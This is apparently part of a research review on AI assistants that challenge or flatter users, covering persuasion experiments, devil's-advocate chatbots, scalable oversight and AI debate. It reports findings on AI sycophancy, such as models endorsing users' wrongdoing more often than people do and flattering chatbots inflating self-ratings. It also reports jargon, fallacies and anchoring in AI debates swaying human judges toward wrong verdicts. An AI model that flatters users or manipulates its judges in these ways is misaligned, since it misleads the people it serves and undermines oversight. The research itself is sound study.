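In all these experiments, the researchers described the AI neutrally or said little about it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested what happens when people have a reason to distrust the AI. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, then tried over three rounds to persuade each person of the economists' view.

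Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing about bias. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it. In the remaining half, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data had a liberal skew, and Democrats read that it had a conservative one.

Half of those who read about a partisan skew also received a stronger version, reproduced in DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint, which gave true information about the political record of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had donated to Democrats, and Democrats read that he had given a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the other party.

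| What people read beforehand | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| AI systems can be biased | About the same as with no warning |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other side | 0.93 |
| The same, with Altman's political record | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced the effect by 28%. It also made complete reversals rarer among people who had held the belief strongly, with 22% giving it up entirely, compared with 34% of those who received no warning.

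People who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. They would probably have written less if they had used the warning as an excuse to ignore the AI, so discounting a source can take effort, at least when people expect an opponent. The conversation still corrected their beliefs, but the warning left them slightly less trusting of AI and less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions.

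This is a problem for a contrarian assistant even if it has no political bias. It argues against left-wing and right-wing opinions equally across all its users, but each user sees only her own conversations. If a Republican discusses politics with it every evening, it will defend the Democratic position each time, and she could reasonably conclude that it favours the Democrats. A corrective assistant would sometimes agree with her, which would give her some evidence that it was fair.

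*Just the facts* suggests a partial remedy. Its participants knew that the AI was trying to change their minds and still responded to its evidence. An assistant could therefore tell users that it will look for problems in any opinion, whatever the opinion's politics. Nobody has tested whether this would prevent the loss that DiGiuseppe and Robison measured.

### A worked reply to a mistaken claim

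Suppose a user writes that the Moon landings must have been fake, because the astronauts' photographs of the lunar surface show a black sky with no stars. An assistant might reply as follows:

> You're right that those photos don't show any stars. I still think the landings were real. The astronauts set their cameras for sunlit ground and white spacesuits, which meant exposures too short to pick up faint stars. You can test this by photographing a brightly lit building on a clear night, with the exposure set for the building. The astronauts also brought back 382 kilograms of rock, while the Soviet Union's robotic missions in the 1970s returned about a third of a kilogram. Is there other evidence you find more convincing than the photos?

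Some of these sentences rest on experiments and others mostly on judgement.

| Sentence | Basis |
|---|---|
| You're right that those photos don't show any stars. | **Finding and judgement.** Yeomans and colleagues found that readers prefer writers who acknowledge their arguments. It is a judgement that this also applies to an AI. |
| I still think the landings were real. | **Mostly judgement.** A user should know where the assistant stands. *Just the facts* found that people still responded when they knew the AI's aim. |
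| The astronauts set their cameras for sunlit ground… | **Finding.** It answers the user's own reason with a fact, as in the 2024 dialogues. Without counterevidence, the conversations in *Just the facts* had no effect. |
| You can test this by photographing a brightly lit building… | **Judgement.** Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that people will accept an argument they can check, even from a source they distrust. None of these experiments tested such an invitation. |
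| The astronauts also brought back 382 kilograms of rock… | **Finding and judgement.** Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructions to provide information worked best. Stopping after one extra fact is a judgement. |
| Is there other evidence that you find more convincing…? | **Judgement.** Her answer would show which evidence to discuss next, but no experiment has isolated the effect of a closing question. |

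The reply is about a third as long as the AI's average message to people in the debating experiment, so it is probably less persuasive than a longer one would be. But the user can check everything in it, and the assistant has fewer chances to make a mistake. If she answers that NASA could have faked the rock too, the assistant should explain how geologists tell lunar rock from Earth rock, without bringing up the photographs.

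## Chatbots instructed to oppose the user

In the conversations about conspiracy theories and economics, researchers chose the conclusion first and then recruited people who disagreed with it. Other experiments have had the AI oppose whatever each person thought, as a contrarian assistant would, so they are the most direct evidence on whether such an assistant would work. Most concern political questions with no agreed answer, so they can show whether people became less extreme or less certain, but not whether they came closer to the truth.

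### Proposals for AI that challenges people

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, complain that commercial chatbots are servile, and ask what people might gain from AI that is disagreeable, critical, confrontational or even rude. They suggest that such AI could make people confront their assumptions or become more resilient. One of their trial systems, Debbie Downer, was a contrarian assistant that harshly criticised any idea the user gave it. Another was a game that insulted players, who had to agree with each insult in a creative way. The game went further than a contrarian assistant needs to, because it attacked the users themselves rather than their beliefs.

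Cai and colleagues set three conditions for using antagonism responsibly: consent, context and framing. Consent means users must opt in. The researchers suspect that the benefits depend on the user being in control, as they may in therapy that uses role-play. Context means choosing the right time and place, and some people at their design workshop thought the AI should first check the user's mood. Framing means giving the hostility a reason or a story, for example by having the AI play a difficult character so that a teenager can practise dealing with one. A man who mentions at midnight that he was right to leave his job has met none of these conditions, whereas a woman who asks an assistant to tear apart her grant application before she submits it has met all three.

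These conditions come from Cai and colleagues' own trials and a workshop where 17 people designed fictional systems, so they are proposals rather than findings. Consent is the most plausible condition, because people who have asked for objections have less cause for reactance. But requiring it limits how much a contrarian assistant can counter confirmation bias, since the people who most need opposition may be the least likely to ask for it.

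Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in a 2024 essay that AI should challenge people instead of obeying them. Sarkar wants it to act as a provocateur that criticises people's work and gets them to think, rather than just doing the work for them. An assistant can do this without always taking the opposite side, so the essay supports a challenging assistant more than a strictly contrarian one.

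### Agreeable and disagreeable chatbots compared

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of a disagreeable chatbot, with three experiments and 3,285 people. Participants rated their position on a political issue and their certainty about it, talked briefly with a chatbot, and rated both again. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to validate participants' views. The disagreeable one had instructions to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives, which is slightly gentler than always opposing them. An unprompted chatbot had no special instructions, and a control chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes each experiment in detail.

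| Experiment | People | Models | Chatbots compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on gun control | 1,083 | GPT-4o | Sycophantic, disagreeable, unprompted and control |
| 2, on abortion, immigration or universal healthcare | 1,019 | GPT-5 | The same four |
| 3, on the role of facts | 1,183 | GPT-5, Claude and Gemini | Sycophantic and disagreeable, each with or without facts, and control |

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These are small changes after a short conversation. The unprompted GPT-4o did not make people significantly more extreme, though the researchers had expected it to. A contrarian assistant would therefore make less difference if it replaced an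 ordinary chatbot than if it replaced a sycophantic one.

Published accounts disagree about whether the disagreeable chatbot moderated people's views. According to the abstract and Hedrih, it reduced both extremity and certainty. But Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* says that disagreeable chatbots made people enjoy the conversation less "without reducing extremity". Iyer was describing the September 2025 preprint, which already contained the 2.28-point reduction, so a revision between these accounts probably doesn't explain the discrepancy.

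The choice of baseline may explain more. Researchers can compare people who used the disagreeable chatbot with the control group or with people who used the sycophantic one. If the sycophantic chatbot makes people more extreme and the disagreeable one has no effect, the two chatbot groups will still differ. The difference reported for the third experiment is between these two groups. The three experiments may also have differed in whether the disagreeable chatbot clearly outperformed the control, and a short news summary could easily have been based on the weakest of them.

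The data best support the claim that people end up less extreme after talking to a disagreeable chatbot than after talking to a sycophantic one. The gap is about five points if Iyer's two figures both use the control group as their baseline. The data also give some support for a small reduction in extremity compared with no political conversation, because the only published figure shows one and Particle.news gives no figures that contradict it. None of the accounts reports that the disagreeable chatbot made people more extreme, so there is no sign that it backfired on average.

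### Facts change opinions and validation makes people happy

A sycophantic chatbot usually gives users facts that support their views and also validates them. If a user supports stricter gun laws, it may list evidence that such laws save lives and tell her how thoughtful she is. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated these behaviors by having some chatbots supply facts and others only validate or disagree.

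People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme opinions than people who had talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Similarly, the chatbot in *Just the facts* had failed when it had to argue without counterevidence. Validation, however, accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

The part of sycophancy that people enjoy differs from the part that entrenches their opinions, so designers could in principle build an assistant that supplies opposing facts and is still pleasant. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested something close to this with 1,035 Americans in two experiments. Participants gave their opinions on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. GPT-4o-mini then argued against each participant's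 most extreme opinion, and everyone knew it was an AI.

One version of the chatbot was blunt, while the other acknowledged the person's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group talked with the AI about firefighters. Across the two experiments, both opposing versions made opinions more moderate by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the control group, with no significant difference between them. That is about 0.3 points on a scale where 5 is the most extreme position and people started at about 4.

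The control group matters because choosing each person's most extreme answer makes regression to the mean likely. In the first experiment, extremity fell by an average of 0.55 of a point across all groups, including the control group, which talked about firefighters, and the differences between groups were not significant. The evidence for an effect on opinions depends on combining the two experiments.

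The chatbot's manner mattered much more for other reactions. People were far more willing to talk again to the version that listened and asked questions than to the blunt one (a difference of 1.35 standard deviations). The listening version also left them warmer towards people who disagreed with them, whereas the blunt version seems to have left them colder than the firefighter conversation did. So an assistant can moderate someone's view of gun laws while increasing their dislike of people who disagree, and an experimenter who measured only views on gun laws would count that as a success.

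### Perceived bias and the choice of chatbot

Participants in the Rathje experiments saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side and the sycophantic one took the participant's. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, people trusted ChatGPT less only after being warned that it favoured the other party. Rathje's participants inferred bias from the disagreement itself.

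This is source discounting, and it is partly reasonable. A user who thinks a contrarian assistant is biased against her opinion is right, but she mistakenly regards the flattering assistant as neutral, so she has no reason to discount the facts it selects. An assistant could tell users about its instructions, but that would help only if flattering assistants did the same.

People also consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them over the disagreeable ones. This suggests that users might abandon a contrarian assistant, but the choice was between two extremes and doesn't show how a disagreeable chatbot would compare with an ordinary one. Flattery may have been part of the appeal, since people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were more inclined to rate themselves above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

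### Opponents with a party or an assigned side

Two experiments from 2026 complicate the finding that opposition moderates opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk to GPT-4.1 about an issue they chose. The chatbot posed as a supporter of their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The baseline was a chatbot that posed as a supporter of their own party and agreed with them.

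None of the other three chatbots made a detectable difference to how extreme people's own positions were. This is hard to reconcile with the Rathje experiments, which also compared agreement with disagreement and found a gap of about five points. Confusion about the chatbot's position is a possible cause, since only 1,456 people identified it correctly, but excluding everyone else did not change the main findings. How opinions were measured may also have mattered. Participants rated a summary of their own words that they had just checked, and people may be more reluctant to disown their own statement than to change their answer to a general question about gun control.

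Disagreement made the conversation less satisfying. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.80 points lower with a disagreeing member of the person's own party and 0.71 points lower with a disagreeing member of the opposing party, but only 0.28 points lower with an opponent who agreed. People seem to have minded disagreement more than party affiliation. Yet they put more effort into replying to the disagreeing opponent, writing fuller and more responsive answers than they gave the agreeable baseline.

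After a chatbot speaking as a member of their own party disagreed with them, people also felt a little colder towards that party and thought its supporters held views further from their own. The change in perceived distance lasted at least four weeks, by which time most of the experiment's other effects had gone. A contrarian assistant that doesn't claim to represent anyone would probably avoid this side effect.

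In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) made the opposition an open part of the task. Some people defended their own view on an issue such as postal voting while an AI argued the other side, and others argued against their own view while the AI defended it. Older research on self-generated arguments gave reason to expect the second arrangement to work better.

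The results went the other way. Immediately afterwards, people who defended their own view had moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the opposite position than people who argued for the opposing view. They had also moved further than people who defended their own view in an essay without an AI, though this comparison is less precise because only 58 of the 527 participants wrote essays, and they were divided between the two sides. The AI's arguments seem to have changed people's minds more than making the opposing case themselves did.

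Zhu and colleagues expected people to defend their opinions more stubbornly in a competitive debate than in a cooperative discussion, but they found no significant difference among people defending their own view. These participants had agreed to a task in which they knew the AI would oppose them, so the experiment nearly met the conditions of consent and framing in *Antagonistic AI*. People may respond differently to an assistant that starts a debate unasked.

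Two further results are reasons not to judge the approach only by immediate changes of opinion. People who defended their view against the AI became less supportive of democratic norms than people who defended it in an essay. Two weeks later, people who had argued against their own view scored slightly higher on taking other people's perspectives, although this result came from an exploratory analysis.

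### An opponent that changes sides

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the strictest contrarian rule, requiring a chatbot to argue against every statement the user made. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, and gave each student an opposing, reinforcing or balanced chatbot running GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. The reinforcing chatbot gave an argument for whatever the student said, and the balanced one gave an argument for it and an argument against it. Each student then discussed the same question with a person who followed a script and began by disagreeing.

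| Chatbot | Students | Changed their stated position | Trust in the chatbot, from 1 to 7 | Replies to the person that expressed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 31% | 5.49 | 39% |
| Opposing | 27 | 59% | 4.56 | 31% |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 33% | 5.17 | 49% |

The 59% who changed position were only 16 students. The difference from the balanced chatbot was statistically significant, but the difference from the reinforcing one just missed significance, although the paper's summary of results says otherwise. A third of the students who talked to the reinforcing chatbot also changed position, which is odd because it agreed with everything they said. Song and colleagues counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change, so some students may have realised that the question was harder than they had thought. Opposition probably accounts for at most 26 to 28 of the 59 percentage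 points, which is the difference from the other two chatbots.

The topic also made persuasion easier, because few students are likely to build their identity around the environmental effects of economic growth. Song and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to politics or religion.

Students trusted the opposing chatbot least, though their average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. They rated whether its advice seemed impartial, objective and credible. A chatbot instructed to disagree is not impartial, so its lower score partly shows that students judged it correctly. It mostly lost their trust in its fairness, and many of them still praised its reasoning.

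Song and colleagues also blame inconsistency, because the chatbot could change sides when the student did. Suppose a student says that growth helps the environment because richer countries can afford clean technology, and the chatbot replies that growth also increases consumption and waste. If this persuades her that growth does more harm than good and she says so, the rule requires the chatbot to disagree again, so it tells her that richer countries can afford clean technology.

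A chatbot instructed always to oppose the user has no position of its own, so it must abandon its argument as soon as it persuades the user. Improving the model would not remove this problem. A user who has seen the chatbot switch sides once knows that its disagreement carries no information. A stubborn user may never notice, because the chatbot changes sides only when she does. The users most likely to find it insincere are therefore those who were willing to change their minds.

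The logic is stronger than the evidence that changing position caused the distrust, since only two of the 27 students mentioned it. One of them complained that the chatbot "changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once", meaning it had broken its instruction to disagree and given in, as a sycophantic assistant would. Three others found it pushy or rigid. Constant disagreement alone may have caused most of the loss of trust, as it seems to have done in the Rathje experiments.

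An experiment by Sun and Wang suggests that people can notice when a chatbot's opinions depend on theirs. Participants discussed self-driving cars with chatbots that either kept their position or changed it to match the user's, and that were either complimentary or neutral (University of Florida, *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*). People could often sense when a chatbot was trying too hard to please. This is only indirect evidence about contrarian chatbots, because the chatbots that changed position moved towards the user's view.

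#### Several agents with fixed views

Song and colleagues suggest replacing the single opponent with several agents that each keep one view. In the student's case, one agent would always argue that growth helps the environment and another that growth harms it, so neither would have to switch sides if she changed her mind. Song and colleagues did not test this. The closest evidence is the staged debate by Shi and colleagues, which got people to look more evenly at material from both sides than a search system did.

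Fixed views would solve the problem of switching, but one of the agents would always agree with the user. She could read that agent's arguments with approval and skim the rest, which she has less chance to do with a single opponent. The agents would also be no more sincere than a single opponent, and their positions would be just as predictable.

The number of agents also matters. Song and colleagues mention earlier work in which people tended to conform when several chatbots made similar arguments. If three agents oppose the user and one supports her, she may side with the majority rather than the better argument. Using one agent for each view would reduce that pressure, but someone would still have to decide which views get one.

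A simpler fix is for one assistant to oppose the user's initial opinion throughout the conversation. It could then welcome her change of mind instead of attacking it. But if the rule resets the next day, the assistant will argue against the opinion it persuaded her to adopt, and if it remembers earlier conversations, it will have a record of the reversal. To stay consistent for longer, it would need to base its view on the evidence and change it only for a good reason. It would then sometimes agree with her from the start, which makes it a corrective assistant.

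## AI challengers in tasks with a correct answer

Making people less certain improves their judgement only if they were too certain to begin with. When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether an AI challenger corrects wrong answers more often than it leads people to abandon right ones.

Whether a contrarian assistant increases the number of correct answers depends on how many people were right at the start. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, 75 of them correctly, and the assistant argues against each person's answer. If it persuades 40% of those who are wrong and 20% of those who are right, 10 people switch to the correct answer and 15 switch away from it, so the number of correct answers falls from 75 to 70.

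If a share *r* of people start out right, an assistant that opposes everyone raises accuracy only when its objections persuade wrong people more than *r*/(1 − *r*) times as often as right people. When 75% start out right, that means more than three times as often. In the experiment by Trouche and colleagues, people rejected their own wrong arguments only about 1.6 times as often as their right ones. If a contrarian assistant's objections had the same ratio, it would lower accuracy whenever more than about 62% of its users started out right.

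### Making people think before they accept advice

Before chatbots could argue with people, designers tried to make people question a computer's advice. One method was the cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. The idea comes from research on medical decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people who made nutrition decisions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. The steps required people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it.

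With these steps, people were less likely to accept wrong suggestions than when they saw only the suggestion and an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Accepting fewer wrong suggestions also doesn't guarantee better decisions overall, because people who become warier may also reject good advice.

Experiments now commonly ask participants to answer before seeing the AI's answer. Everyone in the group and oversight experiments described below did so, but this wasn't enough to stop many of them from deferring to the AI. Those experiments can't show how much answering first helped, because nobody skipped that step.

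Money can also make people more careful with AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice answered more questions but were right less often. Paying them for accuracy reduced how often they sought and followed the advice, and improved their accuracy. An assistant can't pay its users, but they may take similar care when a mistake would have consequences for them.

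### Devil's advocates in group predictions

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, had small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The defendants were real, and the researchers knew whether each had reoffended. Each member made a private prediction, saw one from an AI model called RiskComp, and discussed the case with the others by text. The group's decision was the majority of its members' final predictions. The analysis covers 350 people in 120 groups.

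The researchers had deliberately given RiskComp a weakness by leaving Black defendants with few earlier offences out of its training data. In the cases they chose for the experiment, it was correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% overall.

In most groups, GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as a devil's advocate. It opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial prediction. A static version posted three short criticisms at the start, while an interactive version replied whenever a member argued for the prediction it opposed.

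| Devil's advocate | Groups | Result, compared with 24 groups that had none |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive, against RiskComp | 28 | More accurate decisions |
| Static, against RiskComp | 28 | Followed RiskComp's correct predictions slightly more often, which could be chance (*p* = .062) |
| Interactive, against the majority | 17 | No clear effect |
| Static, against the majority | 23 | No clear effect |

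Accuracy rose by 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about seven percentage points for right-or-wrong decisions. The gain was barely significant (*p* = .047), and the researchers made several comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendants on whom RiskComp had been trained, although groups most needed help with the other kinds.

No version of the critic clearly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp's wrong advice. The experiment also gives little sign of harm, since Chiang and colleagues report no significant fall in how often groups followed its correct advice. RiskComp was wrong in about 44% of cases, which made objecting to it unusually worthwhile.

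The versions that opposed the majority come closer to a contrarian assistant, because they challenged what people already thought. They kept opposing the initial majority even if someone changed her mind. They made no clear difference, although 17 groups are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The results are broken down by whether RiskComp was right, not by whether the group's majority was, so a loss among groups that began with the right answer could have cancelled out a gain among the rest.

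Members of the most accurate groups rated their own success lowest, at 4.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 in groups with a static critic of RiskComp. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than members of groups without a devil's advocate did (3.8 versus 4.4). Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused discomfort. These members may instead have had a more realistic idea of how hard the predictions were.

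People thought the interactive devil's advocates were better collaborators and of higher quality than the static ones, and having a devil's advocate made little difference to how much work the task seemed to be. But some groups lost patience when it repeated itself. One member said "Let the devil dance by its own," suggesting that the group ignore it.

### An assistant that asks questions instead of answering them

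The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, tested a gentler kind of challenge in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a trial with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Participants made decisions in situations that often produce biased choices. None of the situations tested confirmation bias, but the results show whether an assistant that challenges users can reduce other well-known errors.

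One group had no assistant. A second could choose to ask an assistant for advice. A third had to send it at least one message before answering. The last group also had to send a message, but their assistant had instructions to encourage reflection and not give answers. For example, it could ask, "What if you looked at this from the opposite perspective?" All the assistants used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model by late 2026.

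In the sunk cost scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and paid a nonrefundable $30 or $300. A library then offered a better room for free. In the outcome bias scenario, a taxi driver chose the more reliable of two routes to the airport, and the passenger either caught or missed the flight. Participants then chose a route for the next trip. Other scenarios tested anchoring and the effect of a decoy, an unattractive offer that makes a similar one look better. The table gives the size of each effect, so smaller numbers mean less bias.

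| Measure of bias | No assistant | Optional | Required | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra people who kept the hotel after paying $300 instead of $30 | 29 points | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Extra people who chose the less reliable route after a missed flight | 32 points | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Difference in the typical estimate of daily US births after seeing 50,000 instead of 100 | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
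| Fall in the share choosing a cheap magazine subscription when a decoy appeared | 10 points | 18 | 30 | 17 |

The required assistant helped most with the hotel, route and births tasks, but it did so by giving good advice. For the births, it could tell people the approximate number, 9,900 a day. The reflective assistant didn't clearly reduce any of these biases.

The reflective assistant may even have harmed people who would otherwise have chosen well. The library was the better choice whatever people had paid for the hotel. After a $30 payment, about 30% of people with the reflective assistant kept the hotel, compared with about 23% of those without an assistant. After a $300 payment, the figures were about 53% and 52%. The sunk cost effect was therefore slightly smaller with the reflective assistant because more people chose badly after the $30 payment. The required assistant improved choices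 at both payment levels.

Requiring people to use the assistant made the bias worse when they chose a magazine subscription. They could buy an online subscription for $59, a print one for $125, or both together for $125. According to BIT's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), the assistant could explain that the print-only offer was pushing people towards the bundle and still recommend the bundle as the most logical choice.

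The reflective assistant had one apparent success, on a moral problem without an agreed answer. People were more consistent in judging whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man off a bridge. They may have thought about how the two cases resemble each other, but consistency isn't evidence that their answers were right.

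Later, BIT removed the assistants and gave everyone two new scenarios, one about a decoy and one about sunk costs. The groups did not differ significantly. A few exchanges with an assistant evidently didn't teach people to avoid these errors, whereas the detective game *Missing* had reduced bias for at least eight weeks.

Of the participants without an assistant, 94% finished, compared with 83% of those with the optional one, 70% with the required one and 65% with the reflective one. Slow replies probably drove some people away, but the two compulsory assistants took equally long to reply, so delay can't easily explain the five-point difference between them. Perhaps people disliked getting questions back when they asked for help. BIT asked participants how satisfied they were with the assistant but did not publish the answers.

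The dropouts also make the main results less certain, because people who stayed may have differed from those who left. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, such differences could greatly reduce or reverse some of the effects.

### Checking an AI's answer

People can come to believe an AI's answer and then try to confirm it. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this. Scalable oversight is research on how people can reliably check AI systems that know more than they do.

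In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated which answer was right and then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4. They knew GPT-4 was right most of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions. They then spent about 20 minutes checking its answer online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

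After checking online, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened in both groups, and it still happened when the researchers offered later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so confirming a few of them should not be very reassuring. Some people may also have found misleading sources, which would have raised their confidence without any confirmation bias.

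The list of research questions did not help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. The list made people move less towards GPT-4's correct answers, but no less towards its wrong ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions on the lists were likely to help a non-expert, so better questions might have helped.

In an earlier experiment, the researchers tested a stronger kind of challenge. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on similar subjects. Half the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before discussing each question with GPT-3.5. The researchers had recorded the model's own answers beforehand, and three of the four were correct.

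People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had not, which is not a clear overall benefit. The model alone was right 75% of the time. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments did significantly better, with no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. This is some of the best evidence that being challenged can help people who would otherwise be misled, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

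However, participants who read both arguments gave probabilities that were further from the truth on average, even though they answered as many questions correctly as those who hadn't read them. During the conversation, a typical participant who hadn't read the arguments multiplied the odds of the model's answer by about five, compared with about three for one who had. This caution helped when the model was wrong, but three-quarters of its answers were right. Someone who is right but needlessly unsure may delay a good decision or pay for a second opinion.

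Recchia and colleagues stress in the published version of their work that these results cover only simple methods and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The results also depend on how often the AI was right. If it had been right only half the time, the same caution would have looked much more valuable.

### Judging a debate between two AIs

Longer debates might separate true arguments from false ones better than a single pair of arguments. Some AI safety researchers have proposed having two AIs argue for different answers while a person decides which one wins. They hope that defending a lie will be harder than exposing it.

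*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could spoil this advantage. Each of the 369 participants read a debate about a detective story in which one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Unlike the staged debates about abortion, these had a right answer, and participants earned a bonus for finding it.

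In most debates, the researchers altered one side by making it wordier, filling it with jargon, giving it fallacious arguments, or having it exploit anchoring. The altered side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, but none was statistically significant on its own.

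The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only alterations that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. Participants often failed to notice the alterations, and only 30% correctly identified the altered side. Those who did were less likely to choose it (48% versus 63%). Perhaps they discounted its arguments, but people already unconvinced may also have found the alterations easier to spot.

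Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average is about 52%, little better than chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the correct side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. Everyone read a debate, so the experiment also can't show whether people would have done better or worse without one.

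A contrarian assistant could sway its users with the same techniques, and writing at length is especially easy for a chatbot. If these techniques were equally likely to persuade people who were right and people who were wrong, opposing everyone would raise accuracy only if fewer than half had started out right.

Evidence may be more useful. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the others. Better detectives may naturally look for such evidence, so telling people to concentrate on it might not help as much. It would be easy to test this by comparing an assistant that points to one fact that would distinguish the two answers with an assistant that argues at length.

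## Whether people choose, trust and return to an assistant that disagrees

An assistant that corrects people's mistakes can help them only while they use it. Researchers can ask people how much they liked a conversation, how much they trust the assistant and whether they intend to use it again, but they have to observe actual use to measure directly whether people stay or leave.

These measures can give different results. Suppose a man plans to lend his savings to his brother, and an assistant tells him the loan is unwise. He may dislike the conversation but trust the assistant more for being frank. He may tell a researcher that he would use it again, then open a more agreeable app next time. Most studies measure liking, trust and intentions, because a questionnaire can record all three in a few minutes.

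### Replies that approve or disapprove of people's behaviour

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often assistants take the user's side. They gave 11 models requests for advice, descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, and accounts of quarrels in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean percentage points, since the figures for the three sets of messages were 48, 47 and 51. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the quarrels.

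The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a quarrel and read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The reply or chatbot either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how much higher people rated the approving version, on scales from 1 to 7.

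| Rating | Imagined quarrel, with warm or neutral wording (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, with the reply credited to a person or an AI (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and the largest in each experiment was in people's intention to return. The differences were smallest for real conflicts, which come closest to ordinary use.

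Participants who met with disapproval were less sure they had been in the right and more willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval. But they rated the disapproving version lower, much as people in the nutrition experiment disliked the designs that best protected them from wrong advice.

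Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so the results can't show whether approval attracts people or disapproval drives them away. Disapproval of how someone treated a friend is also more personal than an objection to their view of energy policy, so a contrarian assistant might lose less goodwill on less personal subjects. People's intentions are only predictions of their own behavior, and a difference of 0.61 on a seven-point scale can't be converted into the number of people who would leave.

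### A choice between three assistants

In the choice study mentioned earlier, Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral assistant, alongside a sycophantic and a challenging one. Each participant described a personal situation and had three exchanges with each assistant. Afterwards, 54.6% of participants wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

The other two assistants attracted 25.0% and 20.4% of people. These shares follow from the paper's chi-square statistic, which measures how far the choices departed from an even split. The statistic doesn't identify which assistant had which share, so either 20.4% or 25.0% of people preferred the assistant that challenged them.

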